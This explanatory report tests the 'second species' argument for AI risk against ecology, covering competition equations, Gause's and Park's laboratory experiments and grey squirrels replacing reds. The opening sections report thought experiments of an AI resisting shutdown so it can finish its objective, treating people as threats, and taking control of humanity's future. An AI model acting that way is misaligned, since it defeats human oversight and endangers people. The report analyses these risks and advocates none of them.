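# Does a more capable species need malice to displace a weaker one? The evidence from past extinctions

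## The claim that displacement needs no malice

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) use the second species argument to explain why very capable AI could be dangerous. Humans dominate the other animals, and the future of many species now depends on human decisions. An AI more capable than humans would have the same advantage over us, and could push people aside in the same way. The worry is older than the argument. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) recounts in *If We Succeed* that Alan Turing, in a 1951 lecture in Manchester, predicted that thinking machines would not take long to outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control at some stage.

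The second species argument holds that a capable AI could displace humans without hating them. Its defenders infer this from the way humans drove many species out of their ranges, and some to extinction, while feeling nothing in particular about them. Biologists, archaeologists and historians can test the part of the argument that concerns the past.

In this report, malice means wanting to harm another for its own sake, out of hatred or hostility. Displacement is one population's loss of territory, resources or control to another. It does not always end in extinction, which is the death of the last member of a species. Capability is the ability to achieve one's aims across many situations, whether through intelligence, culture, technology or numbers.

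### The argument as its authors put it

Russell, who teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, calls his version the gorilla problem. He defines it as the problem of whether humans can keep their "supremacy and autonomy" in a world with machines of substantially greater intelligence, in a passage of his book *Human Compatible* (2019) quoted in AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future.) Gorillas make a good model because people now decide what happens to them, for example by felling a forest or fencing off a park. In an article drawn from the same book, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell wrote of chimpanzees and other species that survive only because humans "deign to allow it", and of those that humans have already wiped out.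 In Russell and Woodson (2020), a podcast interview, he said that nobody had yet offered even a plausible story of how a less intelligent species could control more intelligent entities forever.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2015) drew the same comparison in a talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* He said that a chimpanzee is about twice as strong, pound for pound, as a fit man, yet the fate of Kanzi, an ape who had mastered some 200 symbols, depends more on what humans do than on what apes do. Bostrom then responded to people who expect to switch off a troublesome machine. He asked why the chimpanzees never switched off humanity, or why the Neanderthals, the human species that lived in Europe and western Asia until roughly 40,000 years ago, never did, though both had reasons to. His answer was that humans anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligent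 machine would do this much better.

The label appears in *AGI safety from first principles*, a 2020 report by the AI researcher Richard Ngo. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can handle most intellectual tasks a person can.) In the argument Ngo described, human intelligence lets people coordinate complex societies and deploy advanced technology, which gives them more control over the world than any other species has. AIs will eventually surpass people at the tasks that maintain this control, and if those AIs do not want to obey, humanity could become the second most powerful "species" on Earth. Ngo thought this argument plausible but too dependent on vague concepts, and he broke it into four claims: people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves; those AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals; their goals will conflict with human ones; and their development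 will lead to them gaining control of humanity's future. He defended only a "significant chance" of this outcome, and only if nobody makes a concerted effort to prevent it.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reduced the argument to two sentences in 2024, in the first essay of his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. He wrote that AGIs would be like a second advanced species, more powerful than humans, and that this is scary. He called this "very far from airtight logic" and said he uses it as an aid to intuition when he has only two sentences to explain the risk. If he has time for a third, he adds that if superintelligent AIs end up with goals that conflict with human interests, humans will not be able to stop them.

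The most familiar statement about motive comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety. *But why would the AI kill us?* quotes his sentence, which begins "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you" and adds that a human body consists of atoms for which the AI may have another use. Yudkowsky made the point in economic terms in a challenge to the economist Bryan Caplan, which Caplan (2016) reprinted. He imagined an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It has no grudge against anyone, but the opportunity cost of leaving a person alive is the paperclips it could have made from the same matter. Writing in the *New York Times*, Russell (2019) similarly set aside the robot that spontaneously becomes conscious and "decides to hate humans" as a preoccupation of Hollywood and the media.

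### The premises

None of these authors lays out the whole argument step by step with motive included. Put together, their statements come to this:

1. Humans gained control over other species because they were more capable.
2. Many of those species declined, and some vanished.
3. Humans did not need to be hostile to those species for this to happen.
4. AI may become more capable than humans.
5. So the absence of hostility in an AI would be no protection for humans.

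To illustrate premise 1, AI Impacts says that when humans and other animals want the same land for different purposes, humans tend to get their way because of their superior cognitive abilities. Premise 3 contains the claim about motive. Premise 4 is conditional and does not depend on a date.

The conclusion depends on explaining how harm can happen when nobody wishes it. The explanation is indifference, which means giving another's survival no weight when choosing what to do. In his talk, Bostrom describes an example he calls a cartoon, in which someone gives a superintelligent AI the goal of solving a difficult mathematical problem. More computing power would help, so the AI has a reason to turn the planet into a giant computer. People might interfere, so it also has a reason to treat them as threats. The planet and its inhabitants are not part of the goal, but they enter the plan as means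 or obstacles.

Russell similarly argues that a machine would take steps against being switched off because it cannot achieve its objective when it is off, "not because it 'wants to stay alive'". He accepts Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. In his example, making a self-driving car a better driver will not cause it to refuse addresses divisible by 17. On this view, greater intelligence does not bring concern for people. Russell adds that a machine might understand that its plan causes trouble for humans and still not count the trouble as a problem, because nothing in its objective makes it one.

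*But why would the AI kill us?* addresses the objection that an indifferent AI might let people live because it had no particular reason to go out of its way to kill them. The essay's reply starts from the premise that the biosphere holds a great deal of energy, which an agent with large goals could use.

### Five attitudes to a harm

"Without malice" covers several different states of mind, and one case that involves no state of mind at all. A shepherd acts with malice if he loses a dog to a wolf and goes on killing wolves for years after his flock is safe, because he wants them dead. He would not be content if they moved to another valley.

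To intend a result is to aim at it, either as an end or as a means. A hunter who shoots a deer for venison intends its death as a means to a meal, and he can do so without hating the deer, or even while admiring it. Carlsmith discusses a case with the roles reversed. Timothy Treadwell, an activist who professed his love for grizzly bears, spent thirteen summers among them in Alaska until one killed and ate him and his girlfriend in 2003. Werner Herzog, who made a documentary about Treadwell, saw only indifference and "a half-bored interest in food" in the bears' faces. Carlsmith warns against making too much of that blankness. An animal can kill whether or not it has feelings, and an AI without malice could still have a mind.

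A farmer mows a meadow in early summer knowing that fawns are hidden in the grass and that the blades will kill some of them. Their deaths are a foreseen side effect, since he expects them but would be just as pleased with his hay if every fawn had run off. He may regret the deaths and mow anyway, in which case he gives the fawns' lives some weight, but less than he gives the hay.

Sailors land on an island to fetch water, and rats from the ship swim ashore and eat the eggs of ground-nesting birds. If the sailors had no idea this would happen, the loss of the birds is an unforeseen side effect. Good intentions towards the birds would not have helped, since the sailors did not know the birds were in danger.

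In the last case, nobody decides on the outcome. Soot darkened the tree trunks of industrial England in the nineteenth century, and dark peppered moths largely replaced pale ones there because birds spotted the pale moths more easily. The dark moths spread through selection, though the birds were only looking for food and the dark moths did nothing to the pale ones. In *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, takes three conditions for selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals differ, they pass on their characteristics, and the fittest variants propagate more successfully. None of these conditions requires intention, or even living things. Hendrycks imagines a chief executive who hands one task after another to an AI because it does the work well and rival firms that hold back are losing ground. The executive's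 role eventually becomes nominal, though no one chose that result. Hendrycks writes that selfishness of this kind "doesn't require malice or even sentience".

People can intend to kill individual animals without intending to wipe out the species. A hunter means to kill a particular deer, but he seldom wants deer to go extinct, and if he hunts for a living he has good reason to want more of them next year. If a thousand such hunters together kill the last herd, they intended each death, but the extinction was a side effect that some of them may have foreseen. Calling the extinction "deliberate" because the shots were deliberate confuses the deaths of individual animals with the loss of the species. People with different attitudes may also contribute to the same extinction. One settler clears a wood for pasture, another shoots the animals that come out of it, and a third hates the animals and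 would gladly see them gone.

People do sometimes intend to end a species. Health workers, for example, have spent decades trying to eliminate the Guinea worm, a parasite that grows inside people and emerges through the skin. They seek its extinction as a means of sparing people pain, so even a deliberate extinction need not involve malice as defined here.

### What the weaker party loses, and by what route

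A species can lose ground in different ways, and the losses need not come in a fixed order. Loss of range means living in fewer places. Lions once lived in North Africa, south-eastern Europe and south-western Asia, but wild lions now live only in parts of sub-Saharan Africa and one corner of western India. A population collapse is a steep fall in numbers. The American bison fell from tens of millions to around a thousand during the nineteenth century, and later partly recovered. An extinct species cannot recover. The last known captive Carolina parakeet died in the Cincinnati Zoo in 1918.

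Loss of control is harder to detect from population counts. Russell defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do, and a population without control has lost that ability to someone else. Domestic chickens are the clearest example. They are very successful by number, with more than twenty billion alive at any time, but people determine where they live, when they breed and when they die.

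The passages quoted above describe different losses. The gorilla problem and Ngo's conclusion concern the loss of control. Hendrycks fears that AI will supplant humans as the Earth's dominant species, which people might survive. Yudkowsky's remark about atoms is about death. One can therefore agree with Russell that chimpanzees no longer control their own future without accepting that chimpanzees, or humans in their place, are bound to die out.

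These losses also happen in different ways. In competition for a resource, one population uses up what another needs. Desert ants and desert mice both eat seeds, so ants that carry off seeds leave less for the mice even if the two never meet. Population theory describes when such competition completely eliminates one side. In direct interference, one party drives off, injures or kills the other to get or keep something else, as lions do when they chase a cheetah from its kill. In predation, the weaker animal is itself the resource. Habitat change alters living conditions for everything in the area. For example, a beaver dam turns a stretch of fast stream into a pond, and insects that need running water disappear from it.

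Only interference and predation bring the stronger party into contact with the weaker one, and only in these does the attacker normally aim to harm individuals. Competition and habitat change can empty a region of the weaker party while the stronger one pays it no attention. Bostrom's planet-sized computer is a case of habitat change, with interference added once people try to stop it. Yudkowsky's paperclip maker uses the matter in human bodies as raw material, which is closer to predation. In Hendrycks's scenario, AIs compete with people for work and positions of influence.

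### What "requires" means

One clear case of a species that died out although nobody wished it harm for its own sake would show that displacement to the point of extinction does not require malice. If a species lost range without malice but survived, that would show only that loss of range does not require malice.

A single case gives no information about how common such extinctions are. Write *C* for an encounter between a more capable population and a less capable one, *M* for malice on the stronger side, and *E* for the extinction of the weaker. The claim that extinction requires malice amounts to

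P(*E* | *C*, not *M*) = 0,

which reads: given a capability gap and no malice, the probability of extinction is zero. One counterexample shows that extinction without malice is possible. It cannot distinguish a probability of one in two from one in a hundred thousand. For that, an investigator needs a reference class, the set of past cases from which to estimate how likely an outcome is in a new one, and the set must include the encounters in which the weaker species survived. Suppose a naturalist lists twenty species that humans extinguished without hating them. If humans had met twenty-five species in all, the list would be terrifying. If they had met fifty thousand, the same list would describe a rare misfortune.

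Even if malice is unnecessary for extinction, it could make extinction much more likely, in which case P(*E* | *C*, *M*) would be well above P(*E* | *C*, not *M*). A sober driver can kill a pedestrian, but drink raises the odds. The argument's last step, "The absence of hostility would be no protection", may mean only that an AI without hostility could still displace humans, which premise 3 supports if the analogy holds. It may also mean that hostility makes no difference to the danger. That stronger reading requires the two probabilities to be about equal, and a list of extinctions without malice cannot establish that.

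## Population theory: when a stronger competitor eliminates a weaker one

Ecologists use a pair of equations to predict whether two species that live on the same resources will coexist or one will eliminate the other. The Italian mathematician Vito Volterra and the American Alfred Lotka developed them independently in the 1920s and early 1930s. The calculation requires no information about what either species wants.

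### The two-species equations

When a species lives alone and its members are few, each has plenty to eat and the population grows at its full rate. Growth slows as numbers rise, and it stops when the population is as large as its resources can support. A second species that uses the same resources adds to the crowding. For species 1 and species 2, this gives:

d*N*₁/d*t* = *r*₁*N*₁ × (1 − (*N*₁ + *a*₁₂*N*₂)/*K*₁)

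d*N*₂/d*t* = *r*₂*N*₂ × (1 − (*N*₂ + *a*₂₁*N*₁)/*K*₂)

- *N*₁ and *N*₂ are the numbers of each species, and d*N*/d*t* is the speed at which a number changes.
- *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the growth rates, meaning the yearly increase per head when there is no crowding.
- *K*₁ and *K*₂ are the carrying capacities, the numbers at which each species would settle if the other were absent.
- *a*₁₂ is the effect of species 2 on species 1. It compares the crowding that one member of species 2 causes species 1 with the crowding that one more member of species 1 would cause.
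- *a*₂₁ is the effect of species 1 on species 2, on the same scale.

For example, if *a*₁₂ is 0.9, ten members of species 2 slow the growth of species 1 as much as nine extra members of species 1 would.

To find out whether species 2 survives, suppose that species 1 has reached its carrying capacity and only a handful of species 2 remain. Then *N*₁ equals *K*₁, *N*₂ is close to zero, and species 2 grows per head at the rate

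*r*₂ × (1 − *a*₂₁*K*₁/*K*₂).

This rate is positive, and species 2 recovers, if *a*₂₁*K*₁ is less than *K*₂. If *a*₂₁*K*₁ is greater than *K*₂, species 2 shrinks towards zero. Likewise, a rare species 1 recovers if *a*₁₂*K*₂ is less than *K*₁. The lecture notes *Stochastic individual-bases models* (2026) call a newcomer's initial growth rate its invasion fitness.

Each of the two species either can or cannot recover from rarity, so there are four possible outcomes. The table shows them for carrying capacities of 1,000 and 800.

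| *a*₁₂ | *a*₂₁ | Can species 1 recover? (*a*₁₂*K*₂ below 1,000) | Can species 2 recover? (*a*₂₁*K*₁ below 800) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.0 | Yes (720) | No (1,000) | Species 1 excludes species 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | Yes (720) | Yes (600) | Both persist |
| 1.5 | 0.6 | No (1,200) | Yes (600) | Species 2 excludes species 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | No (1,200) | No (1,000) | Starting numbers decide |

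When *a*₂₁ falls from 1.0 to 0.6, species 2 survives, although species 1 still has the larger carrying capacity. The numbers at which the two settle follow from setting both growth rates to zero, which requires *N*₁ + *a*₁₂*N*₂ = *K*₁ and *N*₂ + *a*₂₁*N*₁ = *K*₂. The solution is

*N*₁ = (*K*₁ − *a*₁₂*K*₂)/(1 − *a*₁₂*a*₂₁) = 280/0.46, or about 609,

*N*₂ = (*K*₂ − *a*₂₁*K*₁)/(1 − *a*₁₂*a*₂₁) = 200/0.46, or about 435.

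Species 2 has lost almost half the numbers it would have had alone, so the stronger competitor has partly displaced it without driving it extinct.

In the last row, each species harms the other so much that whichever is established keeps the other out. The populations could balance at 400 each, but any small disturbance would push them away from that balance. If the two growth rates are equal, the species that starts with more members wins. A weaker species with a head start can therefore survive against a competitor that would have beaten it if both had started with equal numbers.

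The growth rates do not appear in any of the conditions in the table. They determine how quickly the outcome is reached, although in the last row they can also affect which species wins from given starting numbers. Suppose that species 2 breeds slowly, with *r*₂ at 0.02 a year. In the first row, once it is rare, it changes by 0.02 × (1 − 1,000/800) = −0.005 per head each year, a decline of about 0.5%. At that rate, the population halves roughly every 139 years and takes some 920 years to fall from a hundred animals to one. A ten-year count would show a loss of about 5%, which a run of bad winters could easily explain. An insect population with an *r*₂ of 2 a year would halve in about 17 months under the same competition.

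### The competitive exclusion principle

Competitive exclusion is the elimination of one population by another that uses the same limiting resource more effectively. In *The Competitive Exclusion Principle* (1960), the American ecologist Garrett Hardin summarized the idea as "Complete competitors cannot coexist." According to Hardin, if two populations that do not interbreed occupy exactly the same niche in the same territory, and one multiplies even slightly faster than the other, the slower one eventually dies out. He thought that one would always multiply faster in practice, because no two things in the real world are exactly equal.

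Hardin illustrated the effect of a tiny advantage with an imaginary savings bank that pays one depositor 2% interest and another 2.01%. Whenever their combined savings reach two million dollars, the bank takes one million, in proportion to what each holds. The depositor with the higher rate eventually has everything. At those rates, however, the ratio between the two accounts doubles only about once in 7,000 years, and if they start equal, the poorer depositor has one cent left after roughly 190,000 years. Hardin had geological time in mind, and over a few centuries the two accounts would look almost the same.

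Many ecologists call this Gause's principle, after the Russian biologist Georgy Gause, who published experiments on competing microbes in 1934. The name spread after a British Ecological Society meeting in March 1944 that debated whether species with similar ecology can live in the same place. Hardin considered the name a mistake. Gause drew no general conclusion from his experiments and credited Lotka and Volterra with the theory. The American naturalist Joseph Grinnell had also written in 1904 that of two species with much the same food habits, "One will crowd out the other." Ribeiro (2025), in *Modeling Income Distribution with the Gause-Witt Population Ecology System*, thinks Gause deserves more credit for the equations, since he and the physicist Alexander Witt gave the clearer graphical analysis of the four outcomes.

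Hardin argued that no observation could prove or disprove the competitive exclusion principle. If two similar species meet and one dies out, a believer counts this as confirmation. If both survive, the believer concludes that their niches must have differed and looks for the difference. Hardin quotes Charles Darwin's claim that the imported hive-bee was "rapidly exterminating" the small stingless bee of Australia. Stingless bees still live there, and a defender of the principle would say that the two kinds of bee must live differently enough to coexist. Hardin accepted the circularity and compared the principle to Newton's first law of motion, which physicists also test only as part of a larger theory.

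The principle therefore reliably predicts what would happen if its conditions held. It does not estimate how often they hold, so it cannot show that more capable species usually eliminate less capable ones.

### Tilman's rule: who wins a contest for one resource

The numbers *a*₁₂ and *a*₂₁ measure how much two species harm each other, but not how they do it. The ecologist David Tilman and others explained the case where species compete for a single resource. The population that can persist on the least of the resource wins. Ecologists write this minimum level as *R*\* and call the result the *R*\* rule. Ryabov and Blasius (2011) trace the theory from Robert MacArthur's work in 1972 to Tilman's in the early 1980s.

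*Chesson's coexistence theory* (Barabás, D'Andrea and Stump, 2018) includes a simple model that shows how one species can eliminate another by consuming a resource they share. A population grows per head at the rate *bF* − *m*, where *F* is the amount of the resource, *b* is the growth that each unit of it supports, and *m* is the death rate. The population holds steady when *F* equals *m*/*b*. Suppose a fast-living species has *b* = 0.10 and *m* = 0.30, and a frugal one has *b* = 0.05 and *m* = 0.10. The fast species then needs 3 units of the resource to hold steady, and the frugal one needs 2. With 10 units available, the fast species grows at 0.7 and the frugal one at 0.4. But as both populations grow, they use up the resource. Once it falls below 3 units, the fast species declines while the frugal one still increases. The frugal species keeps growing until 2 units are left, which is too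 little to sustain the fast species, so the fast species dies out.

Tilman's *Resource Competition between Plankton Algae* (1977) compared predictions of this kind with 76 long-term experiments in which two freshwater algae grew together along a gradient of resources. The results agreed with two different models of resource competition. The wider evidence is less consistent. Ryabov and Blasius cite a 2005 paper as experimental confirmation of the rule and refer readers to a 2007 paper for a different view.

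Under Tilman's rule, strength and intelligence help a population outcompete another only if they let it live on less of the shared resource. A more intelligent species could therefore lose to a less intelligent one that needs less food. The rule covers only competition through consumption of a shared resource, so it does not apply when an animal keeps water for itself by driving rivals away from a waterhole.

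A second resource can also change the outcome. If one alga needs less silicate and the other needs less phosphate, each can survive a shortage that limits the other, and both may persist.

### Niche differences and fitness differences

Peter Chesson, in *Ecological Niches and Diversity Maintenance*, separates two ways in which species can differ. A fitness difference is a difference in overall competitive ability. Chesson's measure of fitness, *κ*, starts with how much of its resources a species can harvest, subtracts what it needs to maintain itself, and adjusts for how sensitive its growth is to shortage. A niche difference is a difference in how the species live, such as what they eat. Chesson measures the lack of such a difference as niche overlap, *ρ*, which runs from 0, when the species share no resources, to 1, when they use the same resources in the same proportions. Two species coexist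 if

*ρ* < *κ*₁/*κ*₂ < 1/*ρ*.

If the overlap is complete, *ρ* and 1/*ρ* both equal 1, and any advantage in fitness leads to exclusion, as Hardin said. A fitter species harms another only to the extent that the two overlap, so with less overlap it needs a larger advantage to exclude the other. It must be more than one and a half times as fit if the overlap is two-thirds, and more than ten times as fit if the overlap is one-tenth.

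In terms of the Lotka-Volterra equations, *ρ* is the square root of *a*₁₂*a*₂₁, and *κ*₁/*κ*₂ is *K*₁/*K*₂ times the square root of *a*₂₁/*a*₁₂. In the first row of the table, the overlap is about 0.95 and species 1 is about 1.32 times as fit as species 2. The two species can coexist only if that ratio is below 1.05, so species 2 dies out. In the second row, the overlap falls to 0.73, which raises the limit to 1.36, and the fitness ratio falls to 1.02. Either change alone would have saved species 2.

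One change to *a*₂₁ thus altered both the niche difference and the fitness difference. Barabás and colleagues warn that ecologists often treat the two as separate causes and draw false conclusions. For instance, they reject the claim that Chesson's theory proves that species can coexist stably no matter how similar they are. *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology* (2024) shows that to coexist stably, even two equally fit species need something that makes each limit its own numbers more than the other's. Without it, their relative numbers drift at random until one species disappears.

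Studies disagree about whether niche differences or fitness differences matter more for coexistence. *Niche differences, not fitness differences, explain predicted coexistence across ecological groups* (Buche, Spaak and colleagues, 2022) found that niche differences matter more. *Species interactions constrain adaptation and preserve ecological stability* found the opposite in an experiment with strains of baker's yeast and a lactic acid bacterium. Fitness differences accounted for 48% of the variation in how strongly the two coexisted, and niche differences for less than 9%. This result comes from a single pair of species in a laboratory, so it is weak evidence about species in general, but it shows that niche differences are not always the main protection against elimination.

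### How a weaker competitor can survive

The basic equations assume that every member of one species can meet every member of the other. A refuge breaks this assumption. If species 1 cannot live above the tree line but a hundred members of species 2 can, species 2 may lose the valley and still survive on the mountain. *Spatial structure promotes coexistence, resilience, and synergy in microbial communities* (2026) models microbes that draw nutrients partly from a shared pool and partly from a local supply of their own. Two species could coexist when each fed only from its own supply, but not in a fully mixed pool. In larger communities, the most species survived under complete separation, but partial separation also allowed some coexistence.

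Competitors can also divide a single food source by its age. *Competitive exclusion and coexistence in a model with age-structured resource* (Girel and Richard, 2026) models two predators that live on one kind of prey. Both can persist if, say, one specialises in young prey and the other in adults. If they have the same preferences and one hunts better at every age, the model gives no such stable coexistence.

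Changing conditions can also help the weaker species. Suppose that *a*₂₁ in the worked example is 1.0 in dry years and 0.6 in wet ones. A rare species 2 shrinks by about 0.5% in a dry year and grows by about 0.5% in a wet one, so it recovers if more than half the years are wet. Change that never favours the weaker species would not help it. *Limitations of the Competitive Exclusion Principle* (Savile, 1960) gives the example of the Arctic, where severe physical conditions often override competition and closely related plants with very similar needs grow together. A third species may also help a weaker competitor. Chesson describes a predator that feeds on the dominant species, which then needs more food to replace its losses and so loses some of its advantage.

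These examples rely on the idea that a species is safe if it can recover from rarity. *Resolving conceptual issues in Modern Coexistence Theory* (2022) finds that this test works well for two species but can mislead in other cases. Animals that need company to breed or hunt may persist while numerous but die out once rare, so a decline that looks reversible in the basic equations may not be. With three species, the result of a contest between two can depend on the third, as in rock, paper, scissors, where scissors eliminates paper if rock becomes rare.

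### Motive in the equations

No symbol in the equations stands for a motive. Species 1 might have an *a*₂₁ of 1.0 because it eats the same seeds as species 2, tramples the plants that bear them, or burns those plants out of spite. Species 2 declines in the same way in each case. Ribeiro applied the same equations outside biology, to income in Brazil from 1982 to 2008. The study treated the richest 1% and the other 99% as two competing species and found them mostly in stable coexistence.

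In the theory, exclusion does not require malice, or even awareness that the other species exists. But motive can affect the outcome by changing the coefficients. Suppose species 1 competes with species 2 only for food, with *a*₂₁ at 0.6, and about 435 of species 2 survive. If species 1 hated species 2 and destroyed food it did not need, *a*₂₁ might rise to 1.0, and species 2 would die out. Setting food aside for species 2 would instead lower *a*₂₁. How much malice adds to the danger depends on how much it changes behaviour, which the equations do not specify.

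### What the equations leave out

The coefficients are fixed, so neither species can anticipate anything. In the first row of the table, species 2 declines for centuries without changing its diet or moving away. Even fairly simple behaviour can alter the result. *Interspecific information use facilitates species coexistence in ecosystems* (Tao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) added predators that use information from other predator species. This let more predator species coexist than the exclusion principle allows, and the model reproduced the results of two classic experiments that had contradicted the principle. But foresight could help either side. A weaker party that saw its decline coming could switch to other resources, while a stronger one could remove rivals before they became a threat, as Bostrom argues a superintelligent machine would.

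The equations also assume that each species only harms the other. If species 1 depended on species 2, as herders depend on cattle, *a*₁₂ would be negative, and a decline in species 2 would harm species 1. Researchers have since added culture and chance to such models to study the Neanderthals, and have built related models of AI populations.

The equations also leave out bargaining. Two groups of people can create a niche difference by agreeing to fish on different sides of a bay. Hardin noted that people often restrain competition on purpose. A merchant who expects to win may praise open competition, while one who has doubts tries to form a cartel or lobbies for protective laws. Societies pass laws against monopolies because they know that unrestrained competition tends to produce them. In these examples, the restraint comes from competitors who fear losing, or from a society that can impose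 it on the winner. Antimonopoly laws work only while the state can enforce them against the largest firm.

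## Competition in the laboratory and among introduced species

Microbes and beetles cannot bargain, plan ahead or hold a grudge, so if a biologist puts two such species in one container and one dies out, malice plays no part. Laboratory cultures show what competition can do by itself, and introduced species give some idea of how often it does the same in the wild.

### Gause's yeasts and *Paramecium*

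For *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), Gause grew two species of yeast in sugar solution, separately and together. Both stopped growing while plenty of sugar was left. Yeast turns sugar into alcohol, which killed the young buds at a concentration of about 2%, so each species slowed the other's growth as a side effect of feeding. In tubes with almost no oxygen, the slower-growing yeast made about twice as much alcohol for its volume as the faster one, and it slowed the faster yeast about three times as much as an equal volume of the faster yeast did. With more oxygen, both ratios were 1.25.

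Those experiments ended when growth did, so they could not show whether one species would eliminate the other. To test this, Gause used *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism that eats bacteria. He put twenty *P. aurelia* and twenty *P. caudatum* in a tube with 5 cubic centimetres of salt solution and a fixed ration of one bacterial species. Every day for 25 days, he removed a tenth of the population for counting, spun the tube in a centrifuge, and replaced the old liquid with a fresh supply of food. Each species persisted when it was grown alone. When they shared a tube, both grew for about eight days, and then *P. caudatum* declined. In every further run, one species completely displaced the other.

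A second series, with less food and better water chemistry, showed how this happened. On the same ration, *P. aurelia* alone reached a volume of 105 units and *P. caudatum* only 64, so a unit of *P. caudatum* needed 1.64 times as much food. On the fifth day, a mixed culture held about 65 units of *P. aurelia* and 25 of *P. caudatum*, which together needed as much food as 65 + 25 × 1.64, or 106, units of *P. aurelia*. This was as much as the ration could support, so from then on one species could gain only what the other lost. Gause removed a tenth of each population every day, and *P. aurelia*, which multiplied faster, replaced its own losses and part of its rival's.

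*P. aurelia* was the better competitor only under some conditions. The bacterium that Gause supplied as food gave off waste that slowed the growth of *P. caudatum*. When he and two colleagues left that bacterium out, *P. caudatum* multiplied faster, though *P. aurelia* still tolerated waste better. The winner then depended on whether fast feeding or tolerance of waste mattered more.

Two years later, in *The Principles of Biocoenology*, Gause reported that *P. aurelia* and *P. bursaria* could live together. *P. aurelia* fed more on bacteria floating near the surface, and *P. bursaria* more on yeast that had settled on the bottom, although either could live anywhere in the tube. When Gause added more of one species, the numbers usually returned to their earlier balance, but from some starting mixtures they did not, because waste products interfered. Macmillan's *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?*,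 a textbook summary, adds that *P. caudatum* also survived alongside *P. bursaria*. *P. caudatum* had died out in the other pairing, but it survived in this one because *P. bursaria* ate different food.

Gause also tested a predator. *Didinium*, another single-celled organism, needs to eat a fresh *Paramecium* about every three hours. In clear liquid it ate every *Paramecium*, even in a vessel that held hundreds of thousands of them, and then starved. When Gause left oatmeal sediment in the tube, *Paramecium* in the sediment were safe from attack and could outlast the predator.

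### Park's flour beetles

The American ecologist Thomas Park spent two decades studying a slower competition between two beetles that live in flour, *Tribolium castaneum* and *Tribolium confusum*. He kept them in vials of flour and yeast, alone or together, and counted them every 30 days for up to five years. *Causal Explanation in Laboratory Ecology* (Griesemer 1988) gives the results of Park's 1954 experiment, in which he varied the temperature and humidity.

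| Climate | *T. castaneum* alone (average number) | *T. confusum* alone (average number) | Mixed vials won by *T. castaneum* | Mixed vials won by *T. confusum* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34°C, 70% humidity | 38 | 41 | 100% | 0% |
| 34°C, 30% humidity | 10 | 24 | 10% | 90% |
| 29°C, 70% humidity | 50 | 33 | 86% | 14% |
| 29°C, 30% humidity | 19 | 30 | 13% | 87% |
| 24°C, 70% humidity | 45 | 28 | 29% | 71% |
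| 24°C, 30% humidity | 3 | 26 | 0% | 100% |

One species always eliminated the other, but which one usually won depended on the climate. In four of the six climates, the usual winner sometimes lost. The last row is weak evidence about competition, since *T. castaneum* could not sustain itself in cold, dry flour even without a rival. The row above it is more surprising, because *T. confusum* won 71% of the contests in cool, moist flour even though *T. castaneum* reached much higher numbers there when alone.

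Apparently identical vials had different winners. The geneticist Michael Lerner suspected that the few founding beetles differed genetically from vial to vial, and that the better competitor in each vial did win. If so, large founding groups, which resemble one another more closely, should have given consistent results. Mertz, Cawthon and Park (1976) tested this in *An experimental analysis of competitive indeterminacy in Tribolium* and got mixed outcomes from large groups as well as small ones, which points to luck in individual births and deaths. *Determinism vs. stochasticity in competitive flour beetle communities* (2024) likewise notes that random fluctuations can drive the superior competitor extinct. According to *Tribolium beetles as a model system in evolution and ecology*, populations that had won one contest were no more likely to win the next. Arrival order also matters, and *Priority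 determines Tribolium competitive outcome in a food-limited environment* reports that the first species to arrive can gain an advantage. A species with a real advantage therefore has only a probability of eliminating its rival, and in Park's vials that probability was often well below one.

Both beetles also eat eggs and pupae, their own and each other's. In *Park's Tribolium competition experiments*, Edmunds, Cushing and colleagues (2003) call this the primary way the two species affect each other, and say biologists did not fully recognise it until 1970. The best-known demonstration of competition was thus largely a case of mutual predation. The beetles still had no motive beyond feeding, but the experiments do not show what competition for flour alone would have done.

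Edmunds and colleagues also reexamined Park's last experiment, from 1968. In 24 of 25 mixed cultures, one species died out. In the other, both were still alive after 960 days, or more than thirty generations. *T. castaneum* had fallen below ten adults by day 270 and seemed about to die out, but it survived for nearly a year and then increased. They built a model with separate life stages in which strong egg-eating and pupa-eating can produce a stable alternation that lets both species survive. They chose plausible values for the model instead of fitting it to the culture's numbers, so it offers only a possible explanation for the exception.

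### Grey and red squirrels in Britain

Gause thought competition would work differently in nature than in his enclosed vials. He accepted that one crayfish had completely supplanted another in the wild, but he expected related species to coexist wherever the habitat offered each of them a place where it had the advantage. Introduced species provide a test of this expectation, and the grey squirrel is among the most thoroughly studied.

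For about fifty years from 1876, landowners who liked the look of grey squirrels brought them from North America and released them in English and Welsh parks. They meant no harm to the native red squirrel, and few if any of them foresaw what would happen to it. Greys now number more than two million, and reds have gone from nearly all of England and Wales. Estimates of the remaining reds range from about 140,000 to almost 300,000, most of them in Scotland. Some of the losses had other causes. Felling had already reduced the reds' woods, and Highland foresters shot tens of thousands of reds as pests in the early twentieth century.

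Red and grey squirrels seldom fight. In broadleaved woods they eat many of the same seeds, but greys digest acorns better because they tolerate tannins that reduce the nutrition reds can get from acorns. Greys also take nuts that reds bury in autumn. Adult reds usually survive this, but females that are underweight after winter breed less, and fewer young reds settle in the wood. As the old reds die, greys replace them, so a wood can pass from one species to the other without greys killing any reds.

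Disease speeds up the displacement of red squirrels by greys. Greys carry the squirrelpox virus and rarely fall ill, but most infected reds die within a few weeks. In Britain, reds vanished many times faster where greys carried the virus than where they did not. Competition was enough to displace reds in northern Italy, where greys released near Turin in 1948 replaced them over a growing area although biologists had found no squirrelpox there.

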